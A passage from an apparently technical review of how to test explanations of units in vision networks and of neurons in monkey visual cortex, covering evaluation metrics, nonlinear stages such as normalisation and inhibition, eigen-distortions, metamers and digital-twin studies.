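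Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 100,000 images, the same proportion as one category in the ImageNet validation set, and the unit is active on exactly those 100. Every metric in the table below starts at 1. Deleting half of the concept's labels, 50 in all, makes the labels disagree with the unit on 50 images. Accuracy falls only to 99,950/100,000 = 0.9995, because most of the images it counts are the 99,900 without the concept. IoU falls to 50/100 = 0.5, because it ignores images that have no label and on which the unit is inactive.

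The last two columns give the percentage of real units whose score fell by more than the margin, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Metric | Example, half removed | Example, 100 wrong added | Real units, half removed (%) | Real units, wrong added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24 | 70 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46 | 100 |
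| Inverse AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 53 | 100 |
| Difference of averages | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 60 | 99 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94 | 100 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94 | 100 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99 | 100 |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under a precision-recall curve) clearly passed. Correlation failed when the researchers took half of the images from those that activated the unit most, a common way to reduce labelling. This sampling made correlation behave more like recall.

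The margin of 0.001 is arbitrary, but accuracy would fail the test with any positive margin if the concept were rare enough. With a perfect unit, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by only half the concept's frequency, whereas it lowers IoU by 0.5 however rare the concept is.

Random labels also only roughly imitate a poor description, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with narrower and broader categories from WordNet. They call the results essentially identical, which is true of the metrics that clearly passed. But plain AUC fell for 17 per cent of units when the test added random labels and for 52 per cent when it used a real broader category instead. The random version can therefore exaggerate how often a metric misses an error.

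The missing-labels results explain why tests on generated images tend to favour narrow descriptions. These tests label only the generated images as containing the concept, although some control photographs may contain it too. Inverse AUC and the difference of averages are convenient because such missing labels hardly affect them, but for the same reason they barely penalise a description that is too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues still used both metrics in 2026, alongside their correlation on photographs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also reports both a correlation and an AUC, and computes its metrics on held-out images.

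Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with existing images, then combining the two into an F1 score. For the invented unit that responded to striped fuzzy surfaces, the explanation "zebra" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33. "Striped fur" has an F1 of 0.75, and "striped fuzzy surface" has an F1 of 1.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. In a separate experiment on units with known concepts, mostly output units, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect result was 1, and guessing gave nearly 0. Correlation did best, with 0.88. IoU and F1 got 0.81, but precision got 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, probably because most of the wrong descriptions named something unrelated, which precision can reject. Cosine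 similarity did well at first, but in one network its result fell from around 0.9 to below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation, a change that the next layer could easily cancel.

Output units may also differ systematically from the units inside a network. Ji and colleagues note the same limitation, since category labels can be used to check descriptions of units in the final layer but not in the layer before it.

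### What a sound test needs

The test images should differ from those used to form the explanation. Suppose a program tries 100 phrases that have nothing to do with a unit, and scores each by its inverse AUC on 50 generated images and a large control set. The scores will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of the 100 will typically reach about 0.6 by luck. On new images, the same phrase would score 0.5 on average.

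A test also needs a rival explanation that ought to fail. The rival should be plausible, because a test that rejects random phrases may still accept a plausible mistake. "Sky" is a good rival for the "building" direction, and "clock" is a good one for a curve detector. The tester can compare a written description with a narrower version and a broader one. If the rivals score as well as the original explanation, the test gives no reason to prefer the original. The edge detector was a useful rival for the attribution tools because it showed that a map could score well without containing any information about the network.

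Each image must contain the intended feature and no other relevant change. A correct description can fail the test if the feature is missing, and side effects of editing, such as blur, can let a wrong description pass. Whoever checks the images should not know the activations. A similar edit that leaves the feature in place should hardly change the activation.

The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results, and make it larger than the variation expected by chance. That variation can be large for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a set of 5,000 images will contain about five examples, and a single unusual one can change precision by 20 percentage points. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) simulated units and concepts with known true scores. For concepts that appeared in one image in a thousand,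 estimates of AUC converged on the true value much less well than estimates of IoU. The tester can estimate the variation by repeating the measurement on several sets of images of the same kind, then set the margin and the number of images accordingly.

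## What nonlinear stages add to simple features

An explanation can name the right features and still predict a unit's activation badly because it combines them in the wrong way. This is easy to measure in the unit with two crossing edges, whose activation is a / (1 + a + b). Its activations on the four example images were 0.50, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.33. The table compares three formulas on those images, and gives each one's prediction for a blank image, where a and b are both zero. The first two formulas were fitted to minimize squared error.

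| Formula | Variance accounted for | Largest error | Prediction for a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in a | 22% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum of a and b | 93% | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| a / (1 + a + b) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The straight line slopes downward, even though strengthening the preferred edge by itself always raises the activation. The average activation is 0.58 for the two images with a = 2 and 0.47 for the two with a = 3, so the line falls by 0.12 for each unit of a. The squared differences between the four activations and their mean add up to 0.063, and the line accounts for 0.0136 of that, or 22 per cent.

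The weighted sum has both of the right features. With a margin of 0.1, it passes on all four images, so a tester who stopped there would accept it, but it is wrong by 0.49 on the blank image.

### Four operations and the images that reveal them

A weighted sum can't reproduce a unit that depends on a nonlinear stage, a step whose output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. Rectification is the simplest:

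r = max(0, s)

Here s is a weighted sum of the pixels, with each pixel measured from mid-grey. If a pattern of light and dark stripes gives s = 1, shifting it sideways by half a cycle swaps light and dark and gives s = −1. A plain weighted sum always gives opposite responses to such a pair, whereas a rectified unit responds to only one of the patterns.

Pooling combines the outputs of several units into one. The standard example comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the brain's cortex first processes images. Simple cells there behave roughly like the rectified unit. Complex cells also prefer stripes of a certain width and orientation, but respond wherever the light and dark bars fall, a property known as phase invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, describe two models of a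 complex cell. The energy model squares the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and adds them. If φ is the position of the stripes in the image, as an angle, the response is

cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

at every position. The other model, by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, adds up several simple cells that prefer different positions. With four of them a quarter of a cycle apart, the response is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which varies between 1 and 1.41. Without rectification, the four outputs would cancel to zero at every position.

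The half-cycle shift therefore distinguishes a pooled unit from a simple one, but activation maximisation does not, because it produces a single striped image for each. Cadena and colleagues synthesised diverse batches of images by rewarding a large distance between the two most similar images in each batch. If they had rewarded the average distance, the search could have put half the images at one position and half at the opposite one.

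Cadena and colleagues applied the search to VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16. In one fairly early layer, it could increase the distance between the two most similar images by a factor of 2 to 100 while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum. All 256 units in the layer tolerated more variety than units in a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has the same pooling layers, so pooling alone was not enough to produce this tolerance. They also found far less phase invariance in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, although it had learned the same task.

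In divisive normalisation, the activity of a group of units divides the response of each one. Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues (2017), in *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models*, use this form, apart from a factor that restores the sign of y_k:

r_k = |y_k|^γ / (c_k + Σ H_kj |y_j|^γ)

Here y_k is the output of filter k, H_kj sets how strongly filter j suppresses it, and γ is an exponent. The constant c_k sets how much activity is needed before the response starts to level off. In the two-edge unit, γ, c_k and both suppression weights are 1.

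Matched images can distinguish division from a linear-nonlinear model, which applies one fixed function to a weighted sum. The two are easy to confuse because a linear-nonlinear model's response can also level off, and a negative weight on b makes the crossing edge suppress it. The two-edge unit has an activation of 0.50 both at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = 2, b = 1. If the fixed function always rises, the weighted sums for these two images must be equal, so the weights on a and b must be equal and opposite. Adding the same amount to both edges should then never change the activation. But going from a = b = 1 to a = b = 3 raises it from 0.33 to 0.43, so no linear-nonlinear model whose function always rises can fit all four activations.

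Inhibition lowers a unit's activation when a feature is present:

r = max(0, p − q)

where p is the strength of an exciting feature and q that of an inhibiting one. Before rectification this is an ordinary weighted sum with a negative weight, so an explanation that leaves out q is missing a feature as well as a stage. Adding q to a blank image shows nothing, because the output is already zero. The tester has to add it to an image that activates the unit.

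| Stage | Pair of images | Predicted without the stage | Response with the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification | Stripes, then the same stripes shifted half a cycle | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Pooling over positions | The same pair | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Divisive normalisation | a = b = 1, then a = b = 3 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.43 |
| Inhibition | p = 1 alone, then with q = 1 added | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The prediction without pooling is that of one rectified unit, and the prediction without division is that of the linear-nonlinear model matched as above.

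Units deep in a network can depart further from a weighted sum. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, searched a generator's images for ones that produced a chosen activation in units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The images fell around several separate peaks. A linear-nonlinear model with an always-increasing nonlinearity can't have separate peaks over all possible images, because any blend of two strongly activating images would also activate it strongly. This argument is weaker when the search is limited to one generator's images, because the generator may not be able to make the blend.

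### Units activated by an absence

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of inhibition in trained vision networks. It defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Whether a unit meets this definition depends on the image, since a concept may suppress the unit in one scene and have no effect in another.

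Their first example imitates neurons in the fruit fly that motion in one direction excites and motion in the other inhibits. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions, so the fly can distinguish it from simple rightward motion. Hesse and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand and gave it two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and rectifies the results, which gives one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. Let R and L be the strengths of these two signals. The second layer computes

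output 1 = R − L

output 2 = (R + L) / 2

If every motion present has a strength of 1, a sequence with only rightward motion gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a sequence with both motions gives outputs of 0 and 1. The larger output therefore identifies the sequence.

Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, compares the input with a baseline such as a black image and multiplies each input's change by the average gradient between the two. For the second layer, this equals the weight times the signal. On the rightward sequence, R contributes 1 to output 1, and L contributes −1 × 0 = 0. Leftward motion would have reduced output 1 from 1 to 0, but the method gives no credit to an absent signal. The patch of video that most activates output 1 also shows only rightward motion.

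Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first, non-target attribution, explains an output on images from other classes. For output 1 on the two-way sequence, L contributes −1, which reveals the inhibition. The second is to look for the image that minimises a unit's activation before rectification. Here, that image shows leftward motion.

In the second example, a network learned to detect a single green pixel. The 20,000 training images each had between 8 and 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half also had a green one. The network again had two layers, with two channels in each and no bias terms (constants added to a weighted sum). After training, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue pixels and a negative weight from one that responded to green. Suppose each non-green pixel adds 1 to this output and the green pixel subtracts 20. An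 image with ten non-green pixels then scores 10, and adding the green pixel lowers the score to −10.

Standard attribution highlights the ordinary pixels, which supply the positive part of the score but occur equally in both classes. Non-target attribution and minimisation both pick out the green pixel. But "this output responds to the absence of green" is an incomplete explanation, because the output also requires other pixels to be present. A completely black image contains no green, yet a network without bias terms gives it a score of exactly zero.

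Minimising the activation would also fail to reveal the suppression in the two-edge unit. The search would bring the activation to zero by removing the preferred edge, and could leave the crossing edge at any strength. Holding a at 2 would expose the crossing edge, because the search could then change nothing else.

Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each. The table gives average activations. The transformer's column uses the lowest value anywhere in the image, so its numbers are on a different scale.

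| Pasted patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| From the most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| From the least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

Covering a corner can't explain the drop in the last row, because a random patch covers just as much. The difference between these patches and random ones was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Earlier blocks of ResNet-50 showed the effect too, though it was much smaller in the middle of the network.

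Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. That is probably right by their definition, but the definition is easy to meet, because a unit with negative weights will usually have some pattern that lowers its activation. They also seem to have measured activations before the ReLU, since the average in VGG-19 fell to −0.38 with patches 64 pixels wide, and a ReLU cannot output a negative value. Later layers receive zero for any negative value, however strong the inhibition, so the drops in the table may exaggerate the effect on the rest of the network.

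Hesse and colleagues therefore also tested ResNet-50's predictions. For every validation photograph that the network classified correctly, they found the channel that mattered most for the answer and pasted in the eight patches that activated this channel least. The answer changed for 84 per cent of the photographs, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal also supplies evidence for that animal, so they repeated the test and allowed the patches only to lower activations. The answer then changed for 8.2 per cent of the photographs, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. Inhibition alone thus changed a few answers in a hundred. They call this estimate conservative because they chose the patches for only one channel per photograph.

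The image patches that inhibit a channel may be informative. In three examples that Hesse and colleagues show, the channel responds to parts of one animal and is inhibited by similar animals. For example, a Leonberger inhibits a channel that matters for the Border Collie category. This would help to separate similar breeds. However, they picked three of the eight least activating patches by hand for each picture, and the full sets also contain things other than similar animals.

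A phrase such as "A and not B" can correctly summarize how a unit responds to photographs even when B doesn't inhibit the unit. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas finds such phrases from how a unit's activations overlap with labelled regions of photographs. In VGG-19, patches showing B lowered activations to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

An experiment on skin lesions shows why it is useful in practice to look at absent features. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every benign lesion appeared with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the answer "benign". A network corrected this way recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions when patches were added to them. It apparently still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising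 the patch's effect on the "malignant" output as well raised the figure to 43 per cent. Hesse and colleagues say that this removes the bias, because accuracy on photographs without patches equalled that of a network trained without the bias. This claim is too strong, since the corrected network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent with one.

The experiments on trained networks show that a list of exciting features is incomplete, but none of them measured how much better an explanation predicts activations once it includes the inhibiting features.

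### Nonlinear stages in models of vision

Vision scientists often measure the effect of a stage by building a model with and without it. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024) did this for rectification in *Object recognition in primates*. Their model of V1 simple cells applies 7,088 striped filters to an image, rectifies the outputs, and adds them up with learned weights to classify the image as a face or not. They tested it on faces and other objects that varied in position, size and rotation. With moderate variation and a blurred scene behind the object, the model was right 82 per cent of the time.

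Removing the rectification lowered performance by large margins. The model did worse than even one with round filters like those of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without rectification the whole model amounts to one fixed template of pixel weights, which can't keep matching a face when it moves or turns.

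Rectification closed the gap between the two versions of the model, but the model remained much less accurate than AlexNet, an early deep network that was right 99 per cent of the time on the same images. The result concerns what a simple classifier can extract from the filters, so it doesn't establish how a brain or a trained network recognises faces.

The right kind of stage isn't enough if its weights are wrong. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2018) examined a four-layer model of human vision whose last layer applies filters of four sizes and four orientations, followed by divisive normalisation. The model's builders had tuned this layer on distorted photographs that people had rated for quality. The tuned model predicted the ratings better than the structural similarity index did.

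Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested the model on striped patterns. People find fine stripes harder to see on a background of fine stripes than on one of coarse stripes, so the model's response to fine stripes should fall more on the fine background, but it fell by the same amount on both. The database contained distortions that a busy background hides, but apparently too few of the right kind to make the model reproduce this effect.

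In the original model, each filter's normalisation pool included only filters of the same size and orientation. Widening the pool to other sizes and orientations was not enough to fix the failure. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues also had to lower the constants and reweight the pool, giving less weight to activity from coarse filters and more to activity from fine ones. The revised model got the stripes qualitatively right and still predicted the ratings well. Since the model already had a normalisation stage, the improvement came from better weights within it. But Martinez-Garcia and colleagues adjusted those weights by hand with these patterns in mind, so the revised model needs to be tested on other patterns.

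### Eigen-distortions

The stripes exposed a fault because vision scientists already knew what people see in them. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) instead derives its test images from the models. An eigen-distortion is the small change to a photograph that a model predicts will be most or least noticeable among all changes of the same size.

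For the two-edge unit at a = 2 and b = 1, a small change of da in the preferred edge and db in the crossing edge changes the activation by 0.125 × (da − db). The activation therefore changes most when one edge is strengthened and the other weakened, and least when both are strengthened equally. The formula a / (2 + a), which fits the unit perfectly as long as b = 1, predicts a change of 0.125 × da, so it wrongly predicts that changing only b has no effect.

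For a model with many outputs, let M be the matrix that holds the gradient of every output at the photograph. A distortion of size α in direction u moves the outputs by a distance of

α √(uᵀ J u), where J = Mᵀ M

The most and least noticeable directions are the eigenvectors of J with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If these eigenvalues are 100 and 1, people should need ten times as much of the least noticeable distortion as of the most noticeable one before they can see it. J is too big to store for a whole photograph, but a computer can find the most noticeable direction by starting with noise, multiplying it by J, rescaling the result and repeating. A similar procedure finds the least noticeable direction.

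Berardino and colleagues measured the threshold strength at which people could pick out the distorted photograph 75 per cent of the time for each distortion. A good model produces one distortion that people notice at very low strength and another that they notice only when it is strong. The score is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds.

"Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations" compared a four-layer convolutional network with a model based on the LGN. The LGN model has separate channels for bright and dark spots. Each channel filters the image, applies gain control by dividing by the local brightness and then by the local contrast, and rectifies the result. The model has only 12 adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 436,908. Both learned from the same human ratings of distorted photographs. On photographs held out from training, the network's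 predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.86 and the LGN model's at 0.82. But in the new test, with 19 observers and six photographs, the LGN model's eigen-distortions predicted human sensitivity significantly better than the network's.

This result is good evidence that something in the LGN model's structure suits human vision, and extra parameters can't explain it. But the two models differ in filters and depth as well as gain control. Berardino and colleagues ran a better test of gain control by adding its stages one at a time. They used three reduced versions of the LGN model and fitted each separately to the ratings.

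Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, compared all four versions on the same images. If d(u) is a model's sensitivity to distortion u, their method looks for the two distortions u and v for which

log [d(u) / d(v)]

varies most across the models. It then rescales u and v until one of the models is equally sensitive to both. If that model matches human vision, a person should find them equally visible.

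| Version | Gain control | Channels | Visibility of the two rescaled distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN | None | One | Both visible |
| LG | Brightness | One | Only the first visible |
| LGG | Brightness and contrast | One | Only the second visible |
| Full model | Brightness and contrast | Two | Both visible |

The simplest version of the model and the full model came closest to human vision. Adding gain control for brightness made the match worse, and adding gain control for contrast reversed the error without removing it. On this evidence, the value of a gain-control stage depends on the rest of the model, since adding stages did not steadily improve the match. These judgements are tentative because they come from Feather and colleagues' own inspection of the images. Each version was also fitted separately, so the filters differ between versions. Keeping the filters fixed while adding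 a stage would show more clearly what that stage contributes.

### From a closed gap to a mechanism

If adding a nonlinear stage to an explanation closes the gap, the network may use that stage, but there are at least three other possibilities.

Adding a nonlinear stage may improve an explanation because it also brings in a missing feature. In the two-edge example, replacing the straight line in a with the division formula raises the variance accounted for from 22 to 100 per cent. But the formula also brings in the crossing edge, and a plain weighted sum of both edges accounts for 93 per cent, so 71 of the 78 points come from the new feature and only 7 from the division. Similarly, for many units that an absence activates, adding a feature with a negative weight could account for most of the improvement. A tester should therefore add the feature to the simple explanation and refit it first,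 then test it on images like the matched pairs above, on which no linear-nonlinear model can be right.

Extra free parameters can also close a gap. The weighted sum of a and b has three fitted numbers, counting its constant. Allowing a fourth, for the product of a and b, gives

0.667 − 0.367b + 0.1ab

which fits all four images exactly, as well as the division does. At a = 1 and b = 5, this formula predicts an activation of −0.67, while the unit's is 0.14. New images like this one usually expose the problem, provided that they lie outside the range used for fitting. It also helps to compare the stage with another that has as many adjustable numbers. Quaia and Krauzlis' results pass a check of this kind. Their model without rectification had 3,544 inputs to its classifier, twice as many as a model of complex cells, which did almost as well as the full simple-cell model, and four times as many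 as the LGN model.

A different mechanism with the same output is the hardest possibility to exclude. Instead of dividing, the two-edge unit might subtract the logarithm of 1 + b from the logarithm of a and apply the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) to the difference z. The result is still exactly a / (1 + a + b), so we cannot tell the two mechanisms apart from the unit's activation on any image.

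An intervention inside the network can distinguish the two mechanisms. Both have an internal signal that suppresses the response, which is 1 + a + b in the division and the logarithm of 1 + b in the other mechanism. On the image with a = 2 and b = 1, the activation is 0.50 under both. Replacing the signal with its value from an image with a = 8 and b = 0 lowers the activation to 2/9, or 0.22, under division, but raises it to 2/3, or 0.67, under the other mechanism.

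Such alternatives also occur outside invented examples. The two models of a complex cell give nearly the same responses, and telling them apart requires testing finely spaced positions across a quarter of a cycle, over which one model's response stays constant and the other's varies. In a 2017 paper, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues replaced a divisive stage in their vision model with the Wilson–Cowan equations, in which neighbouring units subtract from one another's activity instead of dividing it.

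Hesse and colleagues also list several ways for a network to respond to an absence. The positive part of the activation may come from another feature, an average over the previous layer or a bias term. The inhibition can come from a negative weight or from a normalisation step. In the second case, a concept excites all the other units in a layer, and normalisation then reduces the one unit that it did not excite. This matters for their results because vision transformers rescale the activations at each position by their spread, while the standard VGG-19 has no such step. To find the source of the inhibition in a particular network, an experimenter could identify the earlier units that respond to a pasted patch, set their negative weights to zero and paste the patch again. If the activation no longer falls, the inhibition came through those weights. If it still falls, the inhibition comes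 from a normalisation step or an earlier layer, and freezing the normalisation at its value for the original photograph would help to tell which.

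## How tests of networks differ from studies of biological vision

Suppose a network classifies an image of static as a 3 with high confidence, but nobody who looks at it sees a digit. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte synthesised many images like this in their 2020 digit experiment. In a test of an explanation of the network, the network's answer is the fact to be explained, so it can't be wrong, however odd it looks. In a study of perception, the fact to be explained is usually the response of a person or an animal, and the network is the hypothesis. The table shows how this image bears on different claims.

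| Claim | Prediction | Fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network reports a 3 only for a complete 3 | No 3 from the network | The network reports a 3 | Refuted |
| The network adds up fragments of strokes, joined or not | A 3 from the network, if the static has enough fragments | The network reports a 3 | Supported |
| People see the digit that the network reports | People see a 3 | People see no digit | Refuted |

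An image on which a network's output differs from people's judgments is evidence against the network as a model of human vision, but it may support an explanation of the network. Even if the network's outputs matched people's judgments on every image, we might still lack a good explanation of it.

### Images that a network treats as equal

*MAME*, which describes a search guided by people's feedback, defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues synthesised metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Their search starts with white noise and changes the pixels until the activations at one stage of the network closely match those for a photograph. Later stages depend on that stage, so they match too, and the network puts both images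 in the same category.

If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should also put both images in the same category. Feather and colleagues tested ten networks trained to recognise objects. They asked people to choose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. People recognised metamers from early stages of the networks, but their accuracy fell for later stages and was close to guessing for the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. Four of the first five networks had ranked between first and eleventh on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses, so a network can score well on that benchmark and still fail this test.

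Feather and colleagues did not require a metamer to look identical to the photograph, because a person might notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising objects, and a network trained only to recognise objects need not preserve them. A model of human recognition must pass their test, but passing is not enough, because the network may still respond to differences that people ignore.

Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped considerably, though people still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than photographs. Adding a smoothness constraint to the search helped somewhat, but Feather and colleagues note that it avoids the comparison. The constraint keeps the search from finding some of the patterns that the network treats as equal to a photograph.

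A metamer can also test an explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a unit at the matched stage detects dogs' heads, and the unit has an activation of 0.9 for both a photograph of a dog and its noise-like metamer. The explanation predicts a high activation for the photograph and a low one for the noise, so it fails on purity, unless it was meant only for photographs. In this test, a person only has to check whether the image shows a dog's head.

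### Written descriptions of monkey neurons

Neuroscientists cannot compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, so they often search for images using a digital twin, a network fitted to recorded neurons that predicts their responses to new images. The twin is a hypothesis when they compare it with recordings, but when they use it to test a description of a neuron, its predictions stand in for the neuron's actual responses.

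Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins to describe neurons in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque visual cortex. V4 is a middle stage where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Their procedure resembles the earlier tests that used generated images to check written descriptions, with the twin in place of the unit.

| Step | Where the responses came from |
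|---|---|
| Fit the twins to responses to natural images | Recorded neurons |
| Keep neurons that the twins predict well on held-out images | Recorded neurons, compared with the twins |
| Find the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that activate each neuron most, and the 15 that activate it least | Twins only |
| Caption these photographs and summarise the captions as a hypothesis | No new responses, only a language model |
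| Generate images from the hypothesis and adjust their position, size and rotation | Twins only |
| Compare the responses with those to natural images | Twins only |

The language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a hypothesis about what activates each neuron. If a neuron was active enough at rest to measure suppression, the model also wrote a hypothesis about what suppresses it. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, then produced new images. For comparison, Lad and colleagues applied the same adjustments of position, size and rotation to random photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold. The percentiles are based on the twin's responses to natural images.

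| Area | Aim | Threshold | Images from the hypothesis | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 80.6 | 0.7 |
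| V1 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 47.8 | 4.0 |

A neuron passes if any of its generated images does. With five random images per neuron, the best one would exceed the 95th percentile for about 23 per cent of neurons by chance (1 − 0.95⁵), even without adjusting its position. The reported 8.8 per cent suggests that the comparison used a typical random image instead of the best of several. That would exaggerate the gap between generated and random images but couldn't explain it, since the best of five random images would exceed the 99th percentile for only about 5 per cent of neurons.

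The images therefore contain something that strongly affects the twins. It is less certain that the hypotheses name the right feature. A hypothesis that described clocks could easily pass the test for a neuron that responds to curves, and Lad and colleagues did not compare each hypothesis with a plausible rival. The thresholds are also fairly loose, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th percentile, and each hypothesis came from only 15 of them.

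Lad and colleagues regard V1 as a check against known answers, since the hypotheses mentioned oriented edges, the fineness of patterns and contrast, consistent with decades of recordings. They say the procedure recovered these properties without prior knowledge of neuroscience. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their prompt asked about orientation, size and contrast, and a language model was probably trained on text about V1.

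The missing recordings matter most. Let n(x) be a neuron's average response to image x, t(x) the twin's prediction, and g(x) the prediction from the written description. Then

|n(x) − g(x)| ≤ |n(x) − t(x)| + |t(x) − g(x)|

The final test concerns only the last term. Recordings limit the middle term on natural images like those the monkeys saw, but nobody recorded responses to the generated images. Lad and colleagues kept neurons whose averaged responses correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance. This left 438 V1 neurons (84 per cent of those recorded) but only 205 V4 neurons (52 per cent), so the 96.1 per cent success rate in V4 applies to about half of the neurons recorded there.

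The V4 twin is also a weighted sum of features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the source of the 1.2 million photographs. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the twin, the language model and the image generator may share biases from similar training images. The random photographs show that shared biases can't explain the whole result, but the descriptions could still fit the ResNet's features better than they fit the neurons. Showing the generated images to the monkeys would test this, which Lad and colleagues call an essential next step.

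### Images that suppress a neuron

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons in macaques over several sessions and fitted a model to each neuron. They then searched 500,000 photographs for the ten that the model predicted would activate the neuron most and the ten that would activate it least, which they call preferred and anti-preferred images. To test these predictions, they showed both kinds to the monkeys in a later session, along with hundreds of random photographs.

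Across neurons, the median response to the preferred images was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the median response to the anti-preferred images was at the 5.5th. So the models could find both kinds of image, but if their predictions were exact, the ten best of 500,000 images should be above the 99.99th percentile. A few hundred random photographs are too few to measure a percentile that high. Still, some shortfall is likely, because the highest predictions in a large search tend to include images whose responses the model overestimates. A search for the images that most activate a network's own unit doesn't have this problem, because it uses the unit's actual activations instead of predictions.

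The anti-preferred images also lowered the neurons' firing below its level during the blank grey screen that followed, so they did more than lack the preferred feature. A rectified unit cannot pass on values below zero, but if a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, an image that cuts this rate to 5 can still affect the neurons that receive its output.

Gondur and colleagues measured this difference with skewness, which is near 0 when a distribution has similar tails on both sides and high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of a ResNet-50 after rectification, and 4.43 for units in a late layer.

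Gondur and colleagues also asked people to choose which of two images would produce the larger response. The task was similar to the earlier experiments on feature visualisations, but people received feedback after each choice. For models of ten V4 neurons, people did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred images, and preferred images alone helped little. For ten ResNet-50 units, preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds. Gondur and colleagues conclude that the suppressing features of V4 neurons are easier for people to interpret. The comparison is tentative because it covers only ten of each. It also used model neurons, because the recorded responses were too noisy for people to predict.

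### Models that predict photographs equally well

The IT cortex comes after V4 and is important for recognising objects. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two models of IT responses, one built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained version. The two models predicted responses to natural images almost equally well.

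Prince and colleagues used feature accentuation, which exaggerates a feature in a photograph, to make a series of images for each model and recording site. The model predicted that the neural response would rise by set steps along its series. They showed the images to the same monkey the next day. Responses followed the predicted steps closely for the adversarially trained model and much less closely for the ordinary one. Accentuation with the adversarially trained model mostly strengthened outlines, such as face-like curves, while accentuation with the ordinary model mostly changed textures, such as fur.

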